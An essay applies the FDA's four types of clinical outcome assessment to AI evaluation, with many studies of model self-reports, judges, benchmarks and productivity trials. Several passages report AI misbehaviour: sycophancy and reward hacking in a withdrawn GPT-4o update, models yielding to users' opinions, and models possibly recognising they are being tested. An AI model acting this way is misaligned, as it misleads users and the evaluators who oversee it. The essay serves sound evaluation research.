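# Self-report, observer, clinician and performance measures: the FDA's four types of outcome assessment applied to AI evaluation

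## How the FDA sorts outcome measures by who supplies the evidence

A clinical outcome assessment (COA) is a measure intended to describe or reflect how a patient feels or functions. Examples include pain scales, parents' logs of seizures, psychiatrists' ratings of depression and eye charts. Richardson, Burnell and colleagues note in *Developing and Implementing Performance Outcome Assessments* (2018) that most trials companies submit to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to support a new drug use at least one COA. The FDA sorts these measures into four types according to who or what supplies the evidence: the patient, an everyday observer (such as a parent), a trained clinician, or a standardised task that the patient performs.

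Evaluators of AI systems can likewise ask a model about itself, record what it does in a realistic setting, have people or other models grade its work, or set it a test. Drug regulators have had to be explicit about what each source of evidence can support, because approvals depend on it. The FDA's *Patient-Focused Drug Development* (2025), a guidance document on how to select, develop or modify clinical outcome assessments (COAs), sets out their current scheme.

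### Four ways to measure difficulty walking

In a trial of a drug for a neurological disease that makes walking difficult, the investigators might start with a questionnaire asking patients how hard it was to walk one block or climb a flight of stairs over the past seven days. The answers are a patient-reported outcome (PRO), a report directly from the patient that no one else interprets. An aide may read the questions aloud or mark the form for a patient who cannot hold a pen, provided the aide adds nothing. The FDA considers PROs useful for symptoms, functioning and events as the patient sees them. They are the only direct source of evidence about pain, itch or shortness of breath, because nobody else has access to the feeling. Other people can watch a patient walk, so a questionnaire about walking adds the patient's own view to what they observe.

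The investigators could also ask a husband or daughter to keep a log of falls. This would be an observer-reported outcome (ObsRO), which is a report of observable signs, events or behaviours by someone who sees the patient in daily life and is not acting as a health professional. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016), a glossary the FDA uses for many of its terms, gives a similar example, an observer's log of seizures. ObsROs are most useful when patients cannot report for themselves, as with infants or people with cognitive impairments. The caregiver records only what happened, not how the patient felt. The FDA discourages proxy reports, in which someone else reports the patient's experience as if they were the patient.

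A neurologist might examine the same patient and grade the gait from normal to severely impaired. This is a clinician-reported outcome (ClinRO), a report by a trained health professional that requires clinical judgement. ClinROs suit signs that untrained observers would struggle to interpret. A daughter can see that her father drags a foot, but it takes training to judge how severe the underlying weakness or stiffness is. The Ashworth Spasticity Scale is an established ClinRO on which a clinician grades how strongly a patient's muscles resist when the clinician moves a limb.

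The last type is the performance outcome (PerfO), a measurement of a patient actively carrying out a standardised task under set instructions. For example, a member of staff may use a stopwatch to time a patient walking 25 feet along a corridor. The FDA recommends PerfOs for assessing a patient's level of functioning, particularly where patients may not remember accurately how well they have been managing. Richardson and colleagues add that people may misjudge what they can do, and that someone who never climbs stairs will find it hard to answer a question about climbing them. However, a 25-foot walk is only a small sample of a patient's walking.

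An assessment's type does not depend on its medium. A questionnaire on a tablet is still a PRO because the patient is still the source. The classification of sensor measurements is less settled. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group counts the timed walk as a PerfO whether staff use a stopwatch or ankle sensors. But when a device such as a mobile sensor is itself the source of the measurement, the FDA refers sponsors (the companies or institutions that run trials) to a separate guidance on digital health technology.

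### Whose judgement can enter

*Clinical Outcome Assessments* (Walton, Powers and colleagues, 2015) is the first of two papers from a task force of ISPOR, the International Society for Pharmacoeconomics and Outcomes Research. It defines clinical outcome assessments (COAs) as assessments that human choices, judgement or motivation may influence, and sorts them by whether judgement can affect the measurement and, if so, whose. This principle explains the four types more fully than "who supplies the evidence" does, because three types are named after a reporter but the fourth is named after a procedure.

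In the walking trial, the patient decides whether last week's stairs were "somewhat" or "very" hard, the caregiver decides whether a stumble against the wall counts as a fall, and the neurologist decides where moderate impairment ends and severe impairment begins. The timed walk leaves very little to decide because it is measured with a stopwatch. In an article for the Mapi Research Trust, a non-profit organisation that distributes outcome measures, Donald Patrick and Catherine Acquadro write that a performance test involves no meaningful clinician judgement but is still a clinical outcome assessment (COA), because the patient has to engage with it voluntarily. Someone who is tired or discouraged will walk the 25 feet more slowly than on a better day, even if their disease has not changed.

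This also distinguishes COAs from biomarkers. A biomarker is a characteristic, such as blood sugar or cholesterol, that indicates a biological process or a response to treatment. By the FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's definition, it does not measure how anyone feels, functions or survives. The ISPOR reports instead distinguish the two by how the measurement is made. Walton and colleagues say that a patient's motivation or a rater's judgement has little, if any, influence on a biomarker. Powers, Patrick and colleagues (2017), in *Clinician-Reported Outcome Assessments of Treatment Benefit*, the task force's second report, use the slightly stricter criterion that a biomarker relies completely on an automated process or algorithm.

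Their example is the decision to give a blood transfusion. The transfusion is a ClinRO if doctors weigh the haemoglobin value together with signs and symptoms they have judged for themselves, but not if they transfuse whenever haemoglobin falls to a set concentration. The same distinction applies to medical images. Patrick and Acquadro class a computer's own reading of a scan as a biomarker, while a clinician's report of a fractured vertebra on an X-ray is a ClinRO.

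Biomarkers are harder for anyone to influence, but they are often not the better evidence for the question the FDA asks. A treatment can change a biomarker without helping the patient, so, as Patrick and Acquadro stress, a biomarker needs substantial evidence behind it before it can substitute for a measure of how patients feel or function. For example, a drug might speed up nerve signals in the legs of people who still cannot walk to the shops. Asking patients about their walking, or watching them walk, allows more human influence but is closer to measuring what the treatment is meant to improve.

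### From daily life to an endpoint

Choosing a type of measure is only one step in a longer process. Sponsors are supposed to start by identifying a meaningful aspect of health, which is a part of feeling or functioning in daily life that matters to patients and that a treatment should improve. They should base this choice on evidence, including interviews with patients and caregivers. In the walking trial, the meaningful aspect of health is roughly what the FDA calls lower limb-related function, such as getting out of a chair, crossing a room and managing stairs.

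The concept of interest comes next, and is the specific thing a measure is meant to measure. It can be the same as what matters to the patient, as when a patient who wants relief from nausea rates its intensity. In other cases it is one part of something broader, as walking speed is one part of lower limb-related function. Once the sponsor has settled the concept and chosen a type of COA, the measure produces a score. That score is used in an endpoint, the precisely defined variable that the study analyses. The table shows these steps for the four walking measures. The timed walk row comes from a hypothetical FDA example, and the other rows are illustrations modelled on it.

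| Type | Measure | Concept of interest | Score | Possible endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRO | Questionnaire about walking | Difficulty walking, as the patient experiences it | Total of the answers | Total at 6 months after randomisation |
| ObsRO | Caregiver's log | Frequency of falls that the caregiver observes | Number of falls per week | Average weekly falls in the sixth month |
| ClinRO | Neurologist's rating | Severity of gait impairment | Grade on the scale | Share of patients who improve by one grade or more at 6 months |
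| PerfO | Timed 25-foot walk | Walking speed | Seconds | Time at 6 months after randomisation |

All four rows start from the same aspect of health, but each has a different concept of interest. Changing the source of evidence usually changes what is measured, and the FDA uses pain as an example. Adolescents can rate the intensity of their own pain. Because children aged two or under can't do this and nobody can do it for them, the concept of interest has to be observable pain behaviour, which a caregiver can report. The FDA therefore warns that decisions about concept, context and type may depend on one another, although its flow chart shows them as successive steps.

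The FDA's walking example shows why a sponsor might choose one type of measure over another. Patients live in different surroundings and attempt different things, so two people with equally weak legs may give very different answers about their week. To reduce the effect of these differences, a sponsor can bring everyone into a standard setting and use three performance tests: the distance a patient covers in six minutes, the time taken on the Timed Up and Go test of mobility and balance, and the timed 25-foot walk. But none of these tests alone is enough to support a conclusion about walking in daily life, and the sponsor must also show that the scores are related to what patients do outside the clinic.

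Researchers must also decide how to turn scores into an endpoint. They can use the same daily symptom diary to calculate the average score over the seven days before the week-12 visit or to find the worst score in a seven-day period. Powers and colleagues list several endpoints that a trial could build from the area of an infected patch of skin: the time until the patch disappears, the time until it shrinks by 20%, the share of patients whose patch has shrunk by a set amount after three or four days, and the average area on a given day. Researchers using the falls log might similarly choose between the time to a patient's first fall and the total number of falls. A drug could plausibly delay the first fall without reducing the total, in which case the choice of endpoint would determine whether the trial succeeded, regardless of the log's quality.

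Problems with endpoints are common. Powers and colleagues cite a study of new drug applications that the FDA turned down at first review. The clinical meaning of the endpoints was unclear in 13.2% of them, and results were inconsistent across endpoints in another 13.2%. Powers and colleagues acknowledge that some of those drugs may simply not have worked, so the figures are an upper bound on the share of applications that could have succeeded with better measurement.

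### Context of use and fitness for purpose

Whether a measure is good enough depends on how it will be used. The FDA therefore asks sponsors to state a context of use, which is the population, setting, procedure and decision for which they will use a score. This includes who enters the trial and how ill they are at the start, whether they complete the measure at home or in a clinic, who administers it and how often, and which endpoint it is used to assess. It also includes masking, which means keeping raters or subjects unaware of information that could bias them, such as group assignment.

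A COA is fit for purpose when enough evidence supports it for the stated context of use. That judgement does not automatically apply to other contexts. A walking questionnaire that worked well in a patient registry may not suit a drug trial. Before giving adolescents a questionnaire developed with adults, a sponsor may need new interviews to check that adolescents understand the questions and find them relevant.

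Going from a page of questions on paper to one question per screen on a tablet is unlikely to alter the scores. Lengthening the recall period from one day to seven is likely to alter them, and the FDA considers that such a change may in effect create a new measure.

The FDA sets no fixed amount of evidence that a sponsor must provide. It reviews each part of the sponsor's case, which typically has eight parts, and asks for more evidence where the uncertainty is greater. It may also consider the burden that collecting this evidence would place on patients and drug development. The standard for sufficient evidence may have to be different for a rare disease with few possible participants. This flexibility is sensible, though it leaves a good deal to the reviewers' judgment, and the FDA urges sponsors to consult it early and often.

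### Validity and reliability

Textbooks used to divide validity into kinds. A measure had content validity if it covered everything important in the concept, construct validity if its scores related to other things as theory predicted, and so on. Richardson and colleagues still use these terms. The FDA dropped them in its 2025 guidance, following the 2014 edition of the Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing. It now treats validity as a single property, the degree to which evidence and theory support a proposed interpretation and use of scores, and treats the old kinds as sources of evidence for it.

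For the walking trial, the sponsor could begin by interviewing patients to check whether they read the questions as the developers meant them. Sponsors can gather convergent evidence by checking a measure against others that ought to agree with it. The FDA suggests giving patients the questionnaire and the three performance tests in an early trial and predicting the correlations in advance. It would expect moderate rather than large correlations, because the sponsor turned to performance tests out of concern that patients' surroundings affect their answers. Known-groups evidence comes from comparing patients whose walking differs for independent reasons. If people who need a frame and people who walk unaided get the same scores, something is wrong with the measure.

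With the change, it is no longer enough to call an instrument "validated". The timed walk may be well supported as a measure of walking speed in adults with a given disease but poorly supported as a measure of how freely they get around town.

Reliability is the degree to which scores stay the same when the thing measured has not changed. All scores contain some error, and the FDA's requirement is that the error should not dominate them. There are three main ways to check:

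- Test-retest reliability is agreement between scores from the same stable patients on two occasions. The gap should be long enough for patients to forget their first answers and short enough for their health to stay the same.
- Inter-rater reliability is agreement between different raters who assess the same patients.
- Intra-rater reliability is agreement between one rater's repeated assessments of the same patients, when those patients have not changed.

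For test-retest reliability the FDA generally recommends an intraclass correlation coefficient. Statisticians use several versions. In the simplest, it is the share of the total variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between patients:

reliability = variance between patients ÷ (variance between patients + error variance)

Reliability, like validity, depends on the context of use. If patients' usual times on the 25-foot walk have a standard deviation of 3 seconds, and any one patient's time varies from week to week with a standard deviation of 1 second, the reliability coefficient is 9 ÷ (9 + 1), or 0.9. If the trial admits only mildly affected patients, whose usual times have a standard deviation of 1 second, the coefficient drops to 1 ÷ (1 + 1), or 0.5, even though the test is the same.

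Each type of COA can go wrong in its own ways, so the checks that matter depend on the type. The FDA matches checks to types as follows.

| Where scores may vary | PRO | ObsRO | ClinRO | PerfO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over time, in stable patients (test-retest) | Yes | Yes, but may include rater variation | Yes, but may include rater variation | Yes |
| Between raters (inter-rater) | No | If two caregivers rate the same patient | Yes | If the task needs a trained rater |
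| Within one rater (intra-rater) | No | Yes | Yes | If the task needs a trained rater |
| Between closely related questions | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Between closely related tasks | No | No | No | Yes |

The walking questionnaire has no entry for raters because only the patient can report their own experience. Nobody else can check that report, so the evidence has to come from repeating the questionnaire and comparing answers to related questions. The neurologist's rating needs both rater checks because two neurologists may grade the same gait differently, and one neurologist may grade it differently in March and in May. If a stable patient's grade changes between visits, the cause may be the patient's ordinary variation, a change of neurologist, or a drift in one neurologist's standards, and a simple test-retest figure does not separate these. The FDA therefore advises sponsors to keep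 the same clinician or caregiver with the same patient throughout a trial where they can.

Agreement between raters matters for the falls log if more than one person keeps it, such as a wife at home and a care worker at a day centre. The timed walk needs rater checks only if somebody has to run or score it. A computerised memory test that patients complete alone would need none, though its designers would still want to know whether two supposedly equivalent word lists give the same result.

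### How the scheme developed

The scheme grew out of 2009 FDA guidance that covered only patient-reported outcome (PRO) measures. The guidance explained how the agency would evaluate these measures when companies used them to support claims on a product's label. According to the Mapi Research Trust article, the term "clinical outcome assessment" was introduced at an FDA workshop in October 2011 to stress the source of the information in a measurement. McKown, Acquadro and colleagues (2020), in *Good practices for the translation, cultural adaptation, and linguistic validation*, date the shift beyond patient reports to about 2013. That year the FDA released a roadmap for measuring outcomes in trials, in which sponsors identify a concept of interest and a context of use, then choose among all four types. Congress later defined the term in law in the 21st Century Cures Act. According to the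 FDA's *Focus Area* on these measures, the definition covers measurements of symptoms, overall mental state or the effects of a disease on functioning, and expressly includes patient reports.

Patient reports had a head start, so the other types received less scrutiny. Patrick and Acquadro observed that people had sometimes assumed that clinicians' ratings were valid because clinicians made them, and that systematic work on observer reports was relatively new. When McKown and colleagues surveyed specialists in 2017 about translating outcome measures for international trials, they found detailed recommendations for patient questionnaires and none for the other three types. Some sponsors did not translate clinicians' scales at all, perhaps because they assumed that the clinicians' English was good enough.

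The FDA published a draft of the current guidance on 30 June 2022 and finalised it in October 2025. The guidance gives each of the four types its own appendix, with a worked example. It is not binding. "Should" means a recommendation, and a sponsor may take another approach if that approach satisfies the relevant statutes and regulations.

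## Assigning AI evaluations to the four types

The FDA wrote its scheme for patients. Applying it to AI systems is an analogy that no regulator has endorsed, and it fits some evaluations better than others. The table treats the model as the patient and gives the nearest AI counterpart of each clinical type.

| Clinical type | AI counterpart | Source of the evidence | Whose choices can move the score | Main validity risk |
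|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRO | Model self-report: a model's statement about its own traits, states, reasoning or completed work | The model | The model's, the developer's (through training) and the questioner's (through wording) | The statement reflects training or the prompt, and not the thing it describes |
| ObsRO | Recorded behaviour: what a model does over several steps, ideally in ordinary use | Someone who reads the record | The observer's, in deciding what counts as an event, and the model's | The recorded episodes are not typical of the model's behaviour elsewhere |
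| ClinRO | Grader or judge rating: an assessment by a human expert or a model judge (a language model that rates a model's output or behaviour) | The rater | The rater's, and those of whoever wrote the grading instructions | The rater rewards something other than quality, such as length |
| PerfO | Task performance: results on a standardised task | The model's output under set conditions | The model's, and the evaluator's in choosing prompts, tools and number of attempts | Success on the task does not carry over to real work |

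The developer appears in the first row because training shapes what a model says about itself. A drug company should not coach patients on how to fill in its questionnaire, but an AI developer can hardly avoid doing something similar when it trains a model. A model's written reasoning also belongs in this row when an evaluator reads it as the model's account of why it acted.

Model judges are harder to assign to a type. By the criterion of Powers and colleagues, a fully automated measure is a biomarker, which would put a model judge outside the four types. It still makes sense to put model judges in the same row as clinicians, because their scores can shift in the way human raters' do, and evaluators can look for these faults with the checks they would use on human raters. *Performance Assessment Strategies for Generative AI Applications in Healthcare* (Garcia, Sidulova and Badano, 2025)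 lists some of the known biases. A judge may favour an answer because of its position in a pair, because it is longer, or because the same model wrote it.

### A sorting procedure

The evaluator should first decide whose state the score describes, the model's or the user's. Four questions, asked in order, then settle most cases.

1. Is the subject describing itself? If so, the measure is a self-report, whoever collects the answers and on whatever device.
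2. Is the task standardised? If each subject gets the same task under the same instructions, the measure is at least partly task performance.
3. Does scoring need trained judgement? If it does, the measure is a rating, or a mixture of performance and rating when the task is also standardised. If a fixed rule can produce the score of a standardised task, it is task performance alone.
4. Is the setting everyday or staged? This question is for behaviour that no one set as a task and that takes no expertise to record. A record from everyday use is an observer report. A staged setting brings the measure closer to task performance.

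If an instrument produces the value without anyone's account, effort or judgement, the measure is outside the four types.

Some evaluations are easy to sort. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on five set tasks before its release (METR, 2026). One was a constrained version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a competition to train a small language model in the least time. A clock can score the speedrun, so it measures task performance, like the timed walk. Another task used a dataset of rated conceptual arguments. It is also standardised, but it presumably depends on the earlier judgement of whoever rated the arguments.

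The Remote Labor Index combines a performance task with raters' judgment. According to El País' *Cómo evaluar una IA para delegar tareas en empresas de software*, its developers collected 240 real freelance jobs, each with the client's brief, the necessary files and the work the client accepted. An AI agent gets the same brief, and evaluators assess what it delivers. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 met the required standard on 99 of the 240 projects (41.25%) and Claude Opus 5.5 on 51 (21.25%). The fixed briefs make this a performance task, but the evaluators have to judge whether a logo or a floor plan is good enough. An agent benchmark with a model judge also combines a task with a rater's judgment. Its scores can rise because the agent improved or because the judge changed, so it needs the rater checks that the FDA recommends for performance tests with a trained rater.

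*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) also combines a performance measure with a rating. Hong tested six models on tasks from daily work at Epoch AI, a research group. Because the researchers selected the tasks and gave them to the models as a test, the evaluation is not an everyday observation, despite the phrase "real work" in the title. None of the models met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two that lead its own index of capabilities.

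Staged agentic scenarios are hard to classify under the fourth question. An evaluator might give a model an email account and a routine office job, then record whether it misuses anything it finds. The evaluator chooses the setting, tools and goal and can repeat them for the next model, so the scenario is closer to a performance measure, such as a timed walk, than to an observer measure, such as a caregiver's report of a patient's week at home. However, nobody tells the model what it is being scored on. In that respect, the scenario resembles a neurologist grading a patient's gait as the patient walks in from the waiting room. It works less well if the model recognises that it may be in a test.

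*M-CARE* (Jeong, 2026), a proposed format for case reports on AI behaviour, includes examples from both settings. Eight of its 20 cases are field observations of deployed agents, which count as observer reports as long as the observer only notes what happened. Another eight come from controlled experiments, in some of which models play games such as poker or the Trust Game under different instructions. In one example, cooperation fell from 95% to 20% once the experimenter added instructions. Because the rules are fixed and a program can count the moves, this counts as task performance under the procedure, even though the score describes a disposition rather than a skill.

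A single publication may need sorting number by number. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) contains at least three kinds of evidence about the company's use of coding agents:

- Agents' estimated success on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. This is a measure of the agents' work, though not on a standardised task, and someone or something has to judge success.
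- The median researcher's daily usage reached $2,400 at list prices in October. This comes from an automatic log.
- Asked what they would trade to keep the agents for three months, researchers gave a median answer of 30% of their team's computing power. This is a self-report, and its subject is the researcher.

### Probes, logs and sensors

The FDA's rule that putting a measure in electronic form does not change its type also applies to AI evaluations. A questionnaire for a model is a self-report whether the questions are sent through a chat window or a script. The FDA's exception for sensors applies too, and two AI measures fall under it or come close.

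An interpretability probe is a small classifier that researchers train to detect some property in a model's internal activity, such as whether the model is treating a statement as false. It is most like a biomarker, because its reading indicates an internal process, and researchers need separate evidence that the process is associated with the behaviour they care about. People influence a probe by choosing the labelled examples used to train it, but once it is trained, no one has to interpret the model's activity case by case.

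An automatic activity log is most like a wearable sensor. Software records every command a model runs without having to decide what counts as an event. The log becomes an observer report when someone goes through it and marks particular events, such as each deletion of a file the user wanted to keep. If the marking takes expertise, it becomes a rating. Similarly, the FDA notes that a report of a stroke may count as a clinician-reported outcome (ClinRO) because a health professional has to determine that one occurred.

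Logs can cover far more activity than any observer, but like biomarkers, they can be poor substitutes for the outcome that matters. Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard analysed 300 million logged work events from more than 700 software companies. According to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*, companies produced 30% more lines of code after introducing AI agents, with no statistically significant increase in releases. Code review had become the bottleneck. TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* gives the average review time as 10.48 days, up from 7.03. Using lines of code to measure finished software would therefore have overstated the benefit.

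Some studies start with a log and add a judgement. METR (2026) used 5,305 transcripts of its own staff's sessions with Claude Code, a coding agent, to estimate how much time the agent saved. Estimated time savings for seven staff members ranged from a factor of about 1.5 to 13. The transcripts record what happened with AI, but the time the same work would have taken without it has to be estimated. METR (2026) calls the result a soft upper bound and says the true gain in productivity was probably substantially lower.

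### Who is the patient?

Treating the model as the patient suits questions about the model itself, such as whether it can do a job or tends to deceive people. The treatment can then be a new training method or system prompt. The user can also be the patient, with the model as the treatment, when the question is whether people do better with the model than without it, or with one model than with another.

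The same data can belong to different types under these readings. A four-star score from a user is an outside rating if the subject is the chatbot, and a self-report if the subject is the user's satisfaction.

*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) is an unusually literal example of the second reading. A Google Research team built a chatbot that helps people prepare for a doctor's appointment by gathering context, explaining what to expect and drawing up questions to ask. They randomised 5,960 US adults to a control chatbot with a minimal prompt or to one of two versions of the preparation chatbot, in a ratio of 1:2:2. All three ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash and differed only in their instructions. Most people never started a conversation. The analysis covers 866 conversations with 802 participants and combines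 the two versions of the preparation chatbot.

The primary outcome was a survey that participants completed immediately after the conversation, with responses for 460 conversations. As a secondary outcome, three primary care doctors rated 272 completed sessions without knowing the study's design or which chatbot they were reading. The table shows the share of sessions rated 4 or 5 out of 5. For the doctors' ratings, a session counted only if every applicable step was rated 4 or 5.

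| Outcome | Rated by | Preparation agent | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt prepared for the visit | Participant | 73.8% | 57.0% |
| Confident about what to ask | Participant | 81.4% | 67.1% |
| Satisfied with the tool | Participant | 74.0% | 62.0% |
| Comprehensive | Doctor | 67.2% | 50.6% |
| Suited to the patient's health and goals | Doctor | 98.9% | 90.4% |
| Medically safe | Doctor | 93.7% | 96.4% |

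All the differences except the one in safety were statistically significant.

The doctors read the conversations and graded the chatbot's work. They did not assess the patients, so although the trial seems to pair a PRO with a ClinRO, their ratings are a ClinRO only if the model is treated as the patient. This makes it less surprising that Tan and colleagues found no significant correlation between any survey answer and any of the doctors' ratings. They concluded that patient satisfaction is not a proxy for clinical quality.

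I'd expect that conclusion to hold, but the test was a demanding one.

They tested the correlations against a threshold of 0.30, so they could have missed weaker ones. The doctors also rated nearly every session as safe, which left little variation for the survey answers to correlate with.

Neither outcome shows whether the appointments went better. A follow-up survey after 14 days covered this, but only 59 respondents had seen a clinician by then. Among them, 71.7% of the agent's users and 69.2% of the control group had raised the topics they had prepared, a difference far too small to interpret in a group of that size.

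### METR's trials of software developers

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran METR's first trial of AI as a treatment for slow programming. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks from open-source projects, to which they had contributed for five years on average. The researchers randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI tools. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The effect on time was

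S = (expected time with AI allowed ÷ expected time with AI forbidden) − 1

so −50% would mean that tasks took half as long with AI. Beforehand, the developers predicted −24%. Afterwards, they estimated that AI had given them −20%. The trial's result was +19%. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, they believed they had needed 80 minutes with it, when the average was 119.

The developers reported their task times as well as their estimates of AI's effect, so both measures were self-reports. Screen recordings let the researchers check whether the developers had followed the rules on AI use. Reporting a task time only requires recording a duration, whereas estimating the effect of AI requires judging how long the same work would have taken without it. In the trial, randomisation provided that comparison. Drug trials use the same approach when they ask patients to rate their pain and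 compare the groups, instead of asking each patient how much the drug helped.

The result applies to early-2025 tools. METR tried to update it with a second trial, which began in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first, and more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) estimated the effect at −18% for the returning developers (95% confidence interval −38% to +9%) and −4% for the new ones (−15% to +9%). It considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate AI's benefit. More developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for that reason. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse. A drug trial would have a similar problem if the patients who expected the most from the drug refused to enroll because they might get the placebo.

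METR later surveyed 349 technical workers (METR, 2026). The median respondent thought AI made them 3 times as fast but raised the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how the question was worded. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any subgroup, perhaps because they knew about the first trial. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the sample may be far from typical.

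The gap between speed and value arises partly because they are different concepts of interest. METR (2026) distinguishes how much AI speeds up the tasks people did before they had it, how much it speeds up the tasks they choose now, and how much it raises the value they produce. Suppose a researcher used to spend an eight-hour day on one analysis. With AI the analysis takes four hours, and she spends the other four on a dashboard that would have taken 36 hours by hand but adds only a tenth to the value of her day. Her speed-up is 2 times on the old task (8 ÷ 4) and 5.5 times on the new set of tasks (44 ÷ 8), but she produces only 1.1 times as much value. She could honestly give any of these figures in answer to a survey question about how much AI helps her.

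Informal polls can produce even larger numbers. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic staff estimated on Slack that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR, which was reviewing the company's internal data, treated the polls as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers and because one person's speed-up is not the same as the whole company's.

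A newer design gives every participant AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gave participants eight hours to make the same fine-tuning script run faster, and randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This is a performance outcome for a person and a model working together, with the older model as the comparison, like an established drug in a clinical trial. The pilot covers only one task, and the design cannot show how either model compares with no AI.

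### Two other schemes

Garcia and colleagues, writing from the FDA's centre for medical devices, divide the evaluation of generative AI in healthcare into benchmarking, human evaluation and model-based evaluation. Benchmarking corresponds to task performance. The other two both count as ratings in the four-way scheme, although they differ in practice. Human experts can notice subtle risks to patients, but they are expensive and often disagree. A model judge can grade far more outputs than any human panel could, and can keep monitoring a product after its release. However, its errors affect the assessment of every model it grades, so Garcia and colleagues want evidence that it reproduces human assessments, and further checks over time.

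They also consider how easily test material can leak into a model's development, which is a bigger worry when testing AI than when assessing patients. They cite a study in which subtle changes to HumanEval, a coding benchmark, reduced the performance of 51 models by 39.4% on average. But their scheme has no class for self-reports or everyday observation. They use "human evaluation" to mean evaluation by experts, so the primary outcome of the visit-preparation trial would not fit any of their classes.

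M-CARE is organised around incidents instead of measures. Jeong's opening example is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 because it made the model too flattering. Commentators called the problem sycophancy, reward hacking or an alignment failure, and had no common format for comparing it with similar incidents. An M-CARE report has 13 sections modelled on a clinical case report, including the model's identity and system prompt, its history, the examination findings, alternative diagnoses and possible treatments. One section records the model's own account of its behaviour. Jeong leaves open whether such accounts reflect self-knowledge or are made up afterwards.

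M-CARE adds to the four types by considering causes. Two models may make up facts equally often, one because its training data contained errors and the other because its system prompt told it to answer even when unsure. They could get the same score on a factual test, but the first might need retraining and the second a new prompt. M-CARE also grades the evidence for each case on four levels. Most of the 20 cases are at the lowest two, one rests on a controlled experiment, and none has been independently replicated. Even a well-documented case cannot show how common a problem is. To find that out, evaluators need a measure they can apply to many models or conversations.

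## What models say about themselves

According to the FDA, a patient's own report is likely to be the best measure when the patient knows the answer best and can report it reliably. Patients know best about feelings such as itch, what they do each day, and how much their symptoms disrupt their lives.

People with dementia can be well placed to report on something and still give unreliable answers. Many people with Alzheimer's disease lose insight into their own decline. A man may tell a researcher that he still handles his own money when his daughter has been paying his bills for a year. Handling money is part of daily life, so a questionnaire about it would normally be reasonable, but his answers no longer depend on what he can do. Researchers would learn more from his daughter's record of what he does, or from a standardised task such as counting out change. But he may still tell a nurse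 accurately that his hip hurts, so a sponsor has to establish what he can report separately for each concept.

Evaluators have to do the same with models. An added difficulty is that a language model, unlike an infant, will give a fluent answer to almost any question about itself, whether or not anything inside the model corresponds to the answer.

### Four kinds of self-report

| Kind | How evaluators obtain it | How they score it | What can check it |
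|---|---|---|---|
| Trait questionnaire | Ask the model to rate statements about itself on a numbered scale | Average the ratings for each trait | Behaviour in tasks or scenarios |
| Report of an internal state | Ask what the model detects, prefers or feels | Compare the answer with a state the researchers created, if there is one | Measurements of internal activity, for some states |
| Account of reasoning | Read what the model writes before it answers, or ask for an explanation afterwards | Mark whether the text mentions the thing that influenced the answer | The finished work, and experiments that change the influence |
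| Account of completed work | Read the model's summary or write-up | Compare each claim with the record | Files, logs and repeat runs |

How much outsiders can check for themselves varies widely across these four cases. Anyone with the files can check whether a model ran the tests it says it ran, so the model's own account is rarely the best evidence. But if models have feelings, their own accounts might be the only direct evidence of them.

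In all four cases, training can change the answer without changing what the answer describes. After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further on example conversations and on ratings of its replies. If a model answers the question "Do you flatter people?" with "No, I try to be honest," a rater will probably approve, and training on that approval makes the answer more likely. But it doesn't train the model to disagree with a user who is wrong. The model learns how to respond to such users from other conversations, where raters may well prefer the reply that agrees with them.

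### Trait questionnaires

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave personality questionnaires to six models before and after further training. After the training, the models rated themselves as more open, more agreeable and less neurotic, and their answers on five of six traits varied less from run to run.

The researchers then tested whether such answers predicted behaviour in 12 trained models. The questionnaires covered self-regulation and the Big Five, the traits psychologists most often use to describe personality (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). In one behavioural task, also taken from psychology, the model was told that good cards earned points and bad ones lost them, and it chose how many of 32 cards to turn over. In another, it answered a moral dilemma twice, the second time with a user's contrary opinion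 attached, and the researchers recorded whether it changed its answer to match the user's. Other psychological tasks measured stereotyped associations and how well the model's stated confidence matched its accuracy.

Only about 24% of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant. Of those, 52% ran in the direction that human studies would predict, compared with 50% expected by chance. Among individual models, only the largest Qwen model did clearly better than chance, with 82% of its links in the human direction. Han and colleagues also told models to adopt an agreeable personality. The models' self-rated agreeableness rose sharply (a regression coefficient of 3.95), but their tendency to give in to a user's opinion hardly changed (0.03, p = 0.67).

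One could object that the questions were too general. Whether a model calls itself extraverted is only loosely related to how many cards it turns over, and the same is true of people.

Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) matched questions to behaviour much more closely in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*. They took 155 questionnaire statements about empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness and reworded them to describe how a model advises users. For example, a statement about trying to see the other person's side when upset became a statement about recommending that users do so. They then wrote 2,262 dilemmas, each with one course of action that fitted a statement and one that went against it. Twenty-five models rated the statements from 1 to 7. Each model also advised users on each dilemma 20 times, and a model judge matched each piece of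 advice to one of the two actions.

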